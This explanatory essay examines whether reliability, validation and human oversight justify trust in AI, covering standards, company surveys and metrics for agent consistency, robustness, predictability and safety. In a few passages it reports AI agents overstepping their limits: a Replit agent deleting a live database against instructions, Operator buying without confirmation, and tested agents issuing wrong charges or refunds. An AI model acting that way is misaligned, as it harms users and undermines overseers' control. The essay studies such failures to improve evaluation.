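# Reliability, validation and human oversight as grounds for trusting AI systems

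## What does it mean to say that trust in AI rests on reliability, validation and human oversight?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to rely on it when its errors could harm them. Hospitals use AI to read scans, banks use it to score loan applications and taxi firms use it to drive cars, and the patient, borrower or passenger usually cannot inspect the system. Companies that build or use AI often respond to the resulting doubts by saying that people will trust a system that works reliably, has passed proper tests and stays under human supervision.

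In *The trust imperative*, published by the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Jenny Lindqvist argued that AI will be trustworthy if it is developed using practices that include "testing for reliable accuracy and maintaining a human in the loop". She was giving her own views, not the Forum's. She reported that at a recent conference, only two of more than 100 founders in the room used generative AI (software that produces text or images) for work their business depended on. She blamed poor quality, inaccuracy and "hallucinations", which are invented facts that the software can present as true. She also argued that firms that develop AI this way and treat compliance as fundamental will be best placed to win their users' trust.

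Her argument joins two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people have good reason to rely on a system if it is reliable, validated and supervised. Failure rates, test records and counts of the errors that supervisors catch are evidence about this claim. The second is that people will in fact trust a system that meets these three conditions, which researchers can test by surveying users and observing what they do. People may still distrust a carefully tested system, so a company that has shown its product to be sound has not yet shown that anyone will trust it. Inferring that a system is sound because it is popular is more dangerous, since millions of people may trust a barely tested system, and those who make this mistake bear the harm.

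### Reliability, robustness, validation and monitoring

Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats the wording of international standards, which define a system as reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions. Because the period and conditions are part of the definition, nobody can check a claim that a system is reliable if the claim specifies neither.

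Reliability also differs from accuracy, which is how close results are to the true values. A chatbot that answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly has an accuracy of 90 per cent on that test. Accuracy does not measure whether the chatbot would give the same answers tomorrow, or how serious its ten errors were.

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances change. The change may be accidental, such as a blurred photograph, or deliberate, such as a photograph doctored to attack the system. NIST says a robust system should also limit potential harm to people in unexpected settings. Accuracy and robustness can conflict, as NIST acknowledges, so tuning a system to score well under familiar conditions may make it less robust under unfamiliar ones.

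Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A hospital that validates a program on scans of adults has not validated it for children. Monitoring continues the check once the system is in use. It is necessary because the data the system then receives can differ from the data its developers used to build and test it, a difference known as distribution shift.

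Reliability, validation and human oversight are different kinds of things, though companies list them together. Reliability is a property of the system. Validation gives people who did not build the system a reason to believe or doubt that it is reliable, but does not by itself make it more reliable. Human oversight is for cases the system does not handle reliably. NIST notes that managing the risk may require human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. Heavy supervision can therefore be a sign either that the system is weak or that the company is careful.

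### Three kinds of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight. Oversight is meaningful when a person has the power and position to monitor the system in substance, rather than as a formality, and improves its decisions. It is effective when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. The distinction matters because a company can document a supervisor's powers far more easily than it can show that those powers prevented harm.

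Supervisors can also be more or less directly involved in decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sets out the usual terms. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, typically by approving each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. A human in command determines at a high level what the system does. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the Polish legal site In Principle, includes in this role the power to decide when to use the system, which implies the power not to use it at all.

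When a human must approve each decision, nothing is decided until they sign, whereas a decision that a human only watches stands unless they intervene. Approval can be the stronger safeguard only if the approver is willing to refuse, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Approval also takes time. The EU's expert guidelines, as reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, acknowledge that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A company that advertises "a human in the loop" may mean any of the three arrangements, so a reader has to ask which.

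### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", which became the most widely used definition. The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, and is willing to depend on this whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a quality of the party being trusted. The paper divides it into ability (competence in the relevant field), benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster, beyond any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable). A lack of any one of these can undermine trust.

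Their theory concerned people in organisations, and they restricted the definition to a party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. The theory therefore needs adjustment before it can apply to software. Ability carries over easily enough, but benevolence and integrity make better sense as qualities of the company behind the system. For example, a customer may believe that an insurer's software is accurate and still suspect that the insurer has set it to pay out as little as possible.

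Two arguments from Mayer and colleagues challenge the familiar business claim that trust in AI rests on reliability, validation and human oversight. First, predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes the messenger, employees can predict the punishment, so none will risk bringing bad news. An AI system can likewise be reliable at a job that works against the interests of the person it affects. Second, people will cooperate with someone they distrust if outside controls remove the risk or if they have no alternative. A clerk who uses an AI system's output because a colleague checks every item may be trusting the colleague rather than the system. Oversight can therefore increase the use of a system without increasing trust in it, and a company cannot tell from usage figures alone whether trust has increased.

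*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, extended the idea to machines. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or an automated system) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

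According to Lee and See, trust in a machine can rest on information about its performance (what it does and how dependably), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers made it). Reliability figures and test results are mostly about performance. Lee and See cite research on human relationships in which trust based on an understanding of motives was less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. They also cite work suggesting that proving reliability through procedures may fail to win trust if people's concerns about values go unanswered. Both findings come from dealings between people, so for AI they are predictions that need testing.

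Lee and See also explain that trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, so a company should not simply seek as much trust as possible. Trust above that level is overtrust, which can lead to misuse. Pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot failed to take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when a faulty automated navigation system let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Too little trust is distrust, which can lead to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. A publicity campaign that raises trust without changing the system helps only if people had trusted the system too little. Trust should also vary by function, because a system that is excellent at one task may be poor at another.

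Trust can also fall while accuracy stays the same. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical emergency department where an AI system sorts patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds new explanations of its decisions. Accuracy holds steady, but the explanations turn out to be empty, and some clinicians say they no longer trust the system. Ferrario treats trustworthiness as a set of commitments tied to a system's intended function and setting, including accuracy, robustness, fairness, transparency and auditability. On that view, the clinicians have a point, because the system no longer meets a commitment that mattered to them. The case is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, but it shows that continued accuracy does not answer every complaint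 about a system.

### Where the three conditions come from

Reliability and human oversight both appear in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued in 2019. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it set seven requirements, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025). The first is "human agency and oversight", and the second is "technical robustness and safety", which includes reliability. The others are privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Validation is not a separate requirement. Lawmakers later drafted the binding EU AI Act (2024) to align with these guidelines.

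The NIST framework has the opposite gap, since it lists "valid and reliable" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI but mentions human intervention only when explaining that characteristic and safety. Its other characteristics are safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. (In July 2026 NIST's site carried a notice that a revision was in progress.) The trio in business language thus combines items from two longer lists, and neither supports the idea that the three are sufficient. NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition and the base for the other characteristics, and adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". A recruitment program could sort applications reliably, pass its tests and have a manager sign every rejection,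 and still discriminate or leak personal data.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026), which adapts the methods of reliability engineering to AI, argues that even the narrower claim that a system is reliable is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Failure has to include wrong results and unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy. Operating conditions cover the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system depends on and the attacks it may face. Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it stays valid only while the operating conditions remain materially the same.

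The rule is a proposal, and the paper's fully worked example covers self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Pan and colleagues counted each exit from autonomous mode as a failure, which is not the same as a crash. Waymo had the most failures, 224, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo had driven so much further that its rate was 0.083 failures per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. The example shows why the parts of the rule belong together, since the failure counts without the mileage would have put the two companies in the wrong order.

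An insurer could apply the same rule to an AI system that sorts motor claims. The following case is invented, as are its figures.

| Part of the claim | What the insurer would write down |
|---|---|
| Intended job | Send each claim to immediate payment, ordinary handling or fraud investigation |
| Failure | Paying a claim that the policy excludes; sending an honest customer to investigation; missing a fraud; opening files without permission |
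| Operating conditions | Private cars, one country, damage under £5,000, no injuries, claims made through the insurer's app, a named version of the software |
| Evidence before use | Results on past claims with known outcomes that the developers did not use; a trial period in which staff make every decision and compare |
| Evidence during use | Monthly error rates per thousand claims, successful complaints, and a random sample that staff sort again without seeing the system's answer |
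| Expiry | A new model, new policy wording or a new type of claim triggers fresh tests of whatever the change affects |

How reliable a system appears depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A system that never sends anything to investigation classifies 9,800 claims correctly, which gives it 98 per cent accuracy, though it finds no fraud at all. A rival that catches all 200 frauds and wrongly flags 300 honest customers scores 97 per cent. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed fraud does compared with a false accusation, and accuracy does not measure that. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They would also count it as a success if the system detected that it could not classify a claim and passed it to a member of staff.

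Specifying the operating conditions helps keep the insurer from relying on good test results in situations the tests didn't cover. A hailstorm might bring in a month's claims in two days, with thousands of near-identical photographs of dented roofs, and last spring's tests would be a poor guide to how the system performs. The random sample in the table helps find claims the system has wrongly paid, which would otherwise stay out of the records because those customers have no reason to complain.

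Oversight can vary by queue. A claims handler might approve every referral to fraud investigation, because a false accusation is serious and referrals are few. A supervisor might watch the immediate payments and halt them if the total jumps. The claims director would decide whether the system should handle injury claims at all. None of this shows whether customers trust the system. Most of them cannot choose who or what sorts their claim. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, a customer who submits a claim because there is no other way to get paid may be cooperating without trust.

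## What do companies say about testing and oversight, and what do they do?

Many companies that use AI would struggle to fill in the imaginary insurer's table. For the software company SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), the research firm IDC surveyed 2,375 IT professionals and business managers. Some 78 per cent said they trusted AI completely, but only 40 per cent of organisations reached an advanced level of trustworthiness, judged by practices such as data governance, explainability and risk management. Elsewhere the report describes the 40 per cent as having invested in making their AI demonstrably trustworthy, which is a lower standard because a company can spend money on governance and get little for it.

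Respondents who scored low on trustworthiness trusted generative AI three times as much as traditional machine learning (models that find patterns in data, for example to score loan applications), even though the older technology is easier to explain.

### Fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK

Percentages like these do not explain why companies run AI they have not properly checked. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, looked for explanations in structured one-hour interviews with 15 people who work with AI. They recruited them through their own professional networks, by email and LinkedIn. All 15 worked in Ireland or the UK, for companies that had built AI into their core business and ranged from a few dozen staff to more than 100,000. Nine worked in data analytics, IT infrastructure or cyber security, and the rest had jobs such as marketing,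 product design and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer.

The paper lists who raised each concern, which gives the following counts.

| Concern | People who raised it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or untrustworthy data | 15 |
| A rush to adopt AI without considering or reducing the risks | 13 |
| Too much reliance on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| Too much automation | 10 |
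| Unreliable or inaccurate models | 8 |
| A lack of tools for assessing AI | 8 |
| Too few humans in the loop | 8 |
| Financial pressure on auditors to approve | 2 |

The seven who did not mention unreliable models may not have thought of the issue, so their omission does not mean they considered their own models reliable.

The interviews are most useful for showing what "good faith" means in practice. Interviewees said employees' bonuses often depended on company objectives such as getting a system certified, which gave those assessing the system a reason to pass it. External auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Auditors mostly checked that documents existed and paid less attention to their quality. These allegations are serious, but only two people described financial pressure on auditors, and the paper does not check their accounts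 against audit files.

Companies along a supply chain also rely on each other's good faith. One interviewee said that even after visiting a supplier's data centre and examining its systems, a customer still has to take the supplier's word that they are secure. The customer then cannot honestly assure its own clients that they are. A client at the end of such a chain may have several certificates but no evidence that anyone tested the system for its current use.

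Three of the 15 disagreed in part, saying that existing security measures were sufficient for at least some aspects of their AI. One worked at a company with five layers of protection around its internal models. Another relied on long-standing plans for keeping systems available, including backup buildings, and the third saw little risk of cyberattack even though the system held sensitive data. Two of the three had non-technical jobs, and one was a cyber security analyst. But all three were also among those worried about rushed adoption and reliance on good faith.

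Eight people wanted compulsory human checks at certain points, which one compared to the thresholds at which a pilot has to take over from automated controls. But two warned that reviewers can bring in their own biases, and one argued that a reviewer who owns shares in the company cannot make an unbiased choice between profit and ethics. Human involvement does not protect the customer in the process that a senior data analyst described in finance and insurance. Analysts there prepare versions of a model with different trade-offs between profit and bias, and senior leaders pick one mainly for its profitability.

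With only fifteen participants, found through the researchers' contacts, the study cannot show how common any of this is, but it illustrates how a company that sincerely wants tested and supervised AI may end up without it, because nobody's bonus depends on finding faults.

### How 101 American companies test their AI

*Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* reports a June 2026 survey of 101 leaders in technology and quality engineering (software testing) in the United States. HFS Research ran the survey with QualiZeal, which sells software-testing services. Among the companies surveyed, 57 per cent had generative AI in production, meaning real use rather than trials, and 36 per cent had AI agents in production. Only 31 per cent had a formal framework for validating AI in production.

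Conventional software is deterministic. The same input gives the same output, so a tester can write down the right answer in advance. A generative system can answer one question in many acceptable ways and some unacceptable ones. HFS says that 52 per cent of respondents tested AI with frameworks designed for deterministic software; 16 per cent had left those frameworks unchanged and 36 per cent had made minor adaptations. Another 34 per cent recognised that AI needed a different approach but had not put one into practice, and only 15 per cent had an approach to testing built for AI.

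Adding the two groups together is unfair to some of the companies in the larger one. Suppose a team used to ask each test question once and now asks it 50 times and records how often the system fails. This minor change to the old framework greatly improves what it measures, but the survey does not distinguish such a team from one that has only renamed its test plan.

The answers about measurement better fit the distinction between accuracy and reliability. About 88 per cent of respondents measured accuracy, but 52 per cent measured reliability across diverse inputs and 46 per cent measured safety and robustness against attack. While 14 per cent used an external audit, 49 per cent relied partly on user feedback and incident reports, which arrive after an error has reached someone.

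HFS also reports that 37 per cent of companies run AI in production with no named function accountable for its quality. In 29 per cent, several teams shared the responsibility, and in 8 per cent nobody was clearly accountable. But the survey does not show that all these companies had AI in production. HFS asked all 101 respondents about ownership of AI quality, including the 43 per cent who did not have generative AI in production. Some of the companies without an owner may still have been running trials, where the lack of an owner matters less. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, the true figure could lie between about 28 and 46 per cent.

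Still, the finding matches the interviews, in which ten of the 15 people wanted clearer lines of responsibility. A lack of money may be part of the reason. In the HFS survey, 65 per cent said their quality engineers had taken on AI validation in the previous 18 to 24 months, but only 24 per cent said that budgets and staff had fully kept pace with their wider duties. HFS, whose partner would benefit from the advice, tells companies that cannot fund the work to "close the gap or outsource it".

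The interviewers were university researchers with no testing service to sell, which makes the agreement more reassuring, but 15 people are too few to verify a percentage. To check it properly, a regulator or statistics office would need to ask a random sample of companies for their test records instead of their opinions.

### Do careful companies earn more from AI?

If testing and oversight pay for themselves, companies have a selfish reason to do what they say. The best-known evidence is *The New Economics of Trust* (2026), the second edition of the SAS and IDC report. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, it covers 2,699 managers and specialists in 28 countries and concentrates on banking, insurance, life sciences and government. Among organisations with the strongest practices for trustworthy AI, 62 per cent reported high or very high returns on their AI investments, compared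 with 4 per cent of the laggards. The headline claim that careful organisations are 15 times more likely to do well comes from dividing these two percentages. As Standart points out, this does not mean their returns are 15 times higher. Cyprus Mail's *Firms with trusted AI practices report stronger returns, study finds* (2026) describes returns at least twice as high.

SAS's publicity presents the correlation as a cause. Its release in Business Standard's *As AI adoption scales in India, data quality and governance emerge* says that trustworthy AI measures are "what's powering" the successful organisations. In Germany, SAS (2026) went further and claimed that adopting such measures makes an AI project 15 times more likely to be profitable. This is impossible for most companies, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent and only a company whose chance of success was below 7 per cent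 could multiply it by 15. The figure compares companies at the two ends of the range and does not predict what a company in the middle would gain by improving.

Experience is one of several other factors that could produce the same gap, because it could improve both governance and returns. The 2025 edition reported that organisations with more mature AI invested more in responsible AI, and that those with over eight years' experience had moved on from personal productivity towards better processes and decisions. In an invented example, 60 per cent of 500 experienced companies and 4 per cent of 500 beginners earn high returns, whatever their practices. If 450 of the experienced companies and 50 of the beginners have strong practices, then 272 of the 500 companies with strong practices earn high returns (54 per cent), against 48 of the 500 with weak ones (10 per cent). A survey would find more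 than a fivefold difference even though the practices had no effect.

Good data could have a similar effect. Standart reports that companies with sound data foundations were four times as likely to expect high returns and six times as likely to apply standards for quality, traceability and explainability. Causation may also run the other way, because a company that already makes money from AI can afford more governance. Among the leaders, 85 per cent were raising their spending on trustworthy AI by more than 10 per cent in 2026. The returns are also self-reported, and a manager proud of an AI programme may overstate both its safeguards and its profits.

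The country scores in the 2025 edition are also mixed. Turkey scored higher than Ireland on trustworthiness (3.76 to 3.26 out of 5) but lower on business impact (3.3 to 4.06). National averages are weak evidence about individual companies and cannot rule out a benefit from governance, but these scores make it harder to believe that more governance reliably brings more profit.

Some benefit is still plausible. A lead data scientist told McCormack and colleagues that automatic checks on incoming data caught mistakes sooner than measures of model performance did, and made their source easier to find. Catching errors early should save money, but this account does not show how much. The size of SAS's estimate also changed sharply with the measure. SAS's *Study*, the press release for the 2025 edition, said that organisations which prioritised trustworthy AI were 60 per cent more likely to double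 their returns. To find the effect of these practices, researchers would have to follow similar companies over time and compare those that adopted them with those that had not yet.

SAS has an interest in the answer because it sells software for AI, data management, risk and fraud. In a January release, SAS (2026) cited the earlier finding before advising readers to consult analysts' rankings, many of which it led. IDC's position is also awkward, because it researches the value of trustworthy AI with SAS while rating SAS's products. In September, SAS (2026) announced that IDC had named it a leader in "decision intelligence" platforms. These interests help explain why the publicity presents a correlation as a reason to buy, though they don't make the numbers false.

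### When checking every decision costs too much

The 2026 survey also found that 97.2 per cent of users override AI recommendations at least sometimes. The most common reason was that the system could not provide an explanation, whether or not the user thought the output was right. SAS and IDC treat this mainly as an inefficiency, because a company that buys AI to save time loses some of that time when staff check or redo the work.

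Overriding is also the purpose of human oversight. SAS's chief technology officer, Bryan Harris, said in the same announcement that the best AI agents can be wrong more than 25 per cent of the time on complex tasks. If he is right, the few users who never override anything are the ones to worry about. A company needs to know how many overrides corrected an error and how many replaced a good answer with a worse one, and it cannot learn this from a count of people who sometimes override.

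Commercial pressure nonetheless favours fewer checks. SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes banks as racing towards AI that makes credit, treasury and risk decisions by itself, "even if they can't explain them", in the words of the headline. In the survey, trust was 76 per cent for generative AI but 66 per cent for agents, so banks are planning to hand decisions to the kind of system that people in business trust less.

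Some 73 per cent of respondents to HFS Research's survey had developers or quality engineers review a sample of outputs by hand. HFS considers this inadequate because AI systems make millions of decisions and such reviews miss gradual changes in the data. The objection is only half right, because a random sample can show whether a system is reliable enough. If a company makes a million decisions a month and staff check 1,000 chosen at random, they can estimate an error rate of about 2 per cent to within one percentage point, and repeating the check each month would reveal a substantial rise. But nobody looks at the other 999,000 decisions, so the sample does nothing for most of the customers whose cases went wrong. Protecting each customer requires a check before the decision takes effect or a workable way to appeal afterwards.

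### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, risked losing government business by refusing to let the US defense department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that without proper oversight they could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence and said that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable.

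The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic held to its position, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

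Both sides said publicly that they wanted humans involved in the use of force. They disagreed about who should set that limit and whether a supplier could write it into a contract. Anthropic's willingness to lose the work is better evidence that it meant what it said than any answer to a questionnaire, although a refusal can also help a company's reputation with other customers. That willingness does not show that Claude is reliable enough for the military uses Anthropic was willing to allow.

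## How are reliability and robustness measured?

Companies in the HFS Research survey measured accuracy far more often than reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, behave in real use. They cite two agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. One, from the software company Replit, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The other, OpenAI's Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

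Accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of customer request. The steady agent always completes eight kinds and always fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing any request. Both average 80 per cent. The steady agent's owner can identify the two kinds it fails and send them to staff, after which the agent makes no mistakes. The erratic agent's owner can't do this, because any request might fail, including one that succeeded yesterday.

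### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest therefore has a consistency of 1, while an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², which is 0.36.

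| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Average chance of completing a task five times out of five | 80% | 33% |
| Average chance of completing it at least once in five attempts | 80% | over 99.9% |

The last two rows show why the better agent depends on the job. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version works would prefer the erratic one, but an airline whose customers each get one attempt would prefer the steady one, since the airline can send the two known problems elsewhere.

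Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every time also scores 1. Using too few runs can also inflate the score. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because a few runs often agree by chance.

Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare the kinds of action an agent takes in each run, and their order, since a process that keeps changing is harder to audit. They also measure how much the cost and time vary. They give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that providers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard for the process, counting a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by unsound reasoning, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next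 time.

### Robustness

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by running the tasks under ordinary conditions and again after changing something that should make no difference. The score is a ratio, with a maximum of 1:

robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ ordinary accuracy

An agent that falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. The team calculates separate scores for faults, such as a tool that stops responding; for changes to the environment, such as a database that starts writing dates differently; and for rewordings, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

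Dividing by ordinary accuracy separates robustness from skill, so a weak agent can score well. An agent that completes 30 per cent of tasks both before and after the change scores 1. The ratio also compares only totals, so it can miss changes in individual cases. If rewording makes an agent fail ten requests it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, although the outcome has changed for twenty customers.

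### Predictability

An agent that recognises when it is likely to be wrong can pass the task to a person. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results. One part of predictability is calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent that states 80 per cent confidence on each task in a set completes about 80 per cent of them.

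To calculate calibration error, researchers group tasks by stated confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks:

calibration error = sum over groups of (tasks in group ÷ all tasks) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose an agent reports 90 per cent confidence on 60 tasks and completes 45 of them, or 75 per cent. It reports 60 per cent confidence on another 40 and completes 24, or 60 per cent. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this error from 1 so that higher scores are better, and the agent scores 0.91.

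An agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping staff decide what to check. If an agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but staff cannot tell which tasks it failed. For that they need discrimination, the agent's ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Researchers measure it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.

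Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which takes account of both calibration and discrimination, as their overall measure of predictability. They average (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and again subtract the result from 1. The agent that always claims 80 per cent confidence scores 0.84. An equally accurate agent that claims 95 per cent for each success and 30 per cent for each failure scores 0.98. The second agent has a worse calibration error, at 0.10, but a supervisor would much rather have it because its low confidence identifies every mistake.

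### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

By safety, Rabanser and colleagues mean only that an agent's failures do limited harm. They set rules, such as a ban on changing a booking without permission, and measure compliance as the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of them. When it does break a rule, they give the worst violation in that task a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is then:

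safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three measures and deletes the customer database in one task out of 100. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including this in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The team therefore treats safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in it.

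Agents that pose very different risks can have the same safety score. An agent that commits minor violations in four tasks out of 100 also scores 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 is 0.01, but it is less dangerous than the agent that deletes the database. Because the safety score is an average, a company that wants to exclude disasters has to set a separate limit on severe violations.

### What 15 models scored

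The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. In the 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, an agent answers questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26.

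Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five rewordings of each task, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. In further runs, the team injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20 per cent, or changed the format of data and tools. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

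Accuracy rose steadily with newer models, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The individual reliability measures moved in different directions. Most scores appear only in charts.

The clearest gains were in calibration and compliance. Early models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while newer ones gave estimates closer to their real success rates, especially Claude models. On τ-bench, however, most models remained severely overconfident. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Serious violations were rare, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

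Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, so agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests this is because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Some models had become better at estimating how often they failed without becoming better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

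Most models coped well with faults and format changes, but some handled rewording much better than others. The test may overstate how well they cope with faults. In the team's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the fault reaches the agent, and each retry is more likely to succeed than the last. If the real software works the same way, the agent has to deal with a fault in only about 2 per cent of calls.

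The overall score also understates some of the progress. It leaves out safety, where the newest models did much better. Resistance to faults and format changes makes up two-ninths of the score, and it had little room to improve because most models were already close to the maximum. The low outcome consistency is stronger evidence of a problem than the overall score, because it does not depend on how the team combined its measures.

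Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do. For each set, they used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), and another might have produced different results. They also used a language model to judge safety, which can make mistakes. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero to limit the randomness in a model's choice of words. Agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, and could then be less reliable than these tests suggest. Models that reason at length before answering had no temperature setting and ran on their providers' defaults, which makes them harder to compare with the others.

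The sample of 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks, is also far too small to rule out a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs.

The team also claims that its measures could have exposed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents before release. This is plausible, but the team matched each incident to a measure afterwards and did not test either product as it was before the incident.

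### Would a more capable model be reliable anyway?

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the steady and erratic agents do. Unreliability might disappear if models keep improving, because an agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

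The objection has some force, because the lowest possible consistency rises with accuracy. The erratic agent has the lowest consistency possible for an agent with 80 per cent accuracy, but that minimum is 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. A company whose agent rarely fails therefore has less reason to worry about inconsistency. But few agents would score 99 per cent on demanding tests, and at 95 per cent an erratic agent still has only a 77 per cent chance of completing the same task five times in a row. Greater capability therefore helps with consistency, but consistency still needs to be measured. Capability is even less of a guarantee of safety, since an agent that fails only once in a hundred tasks may still cause harm when it does.

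How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Success half the time, or four times in five

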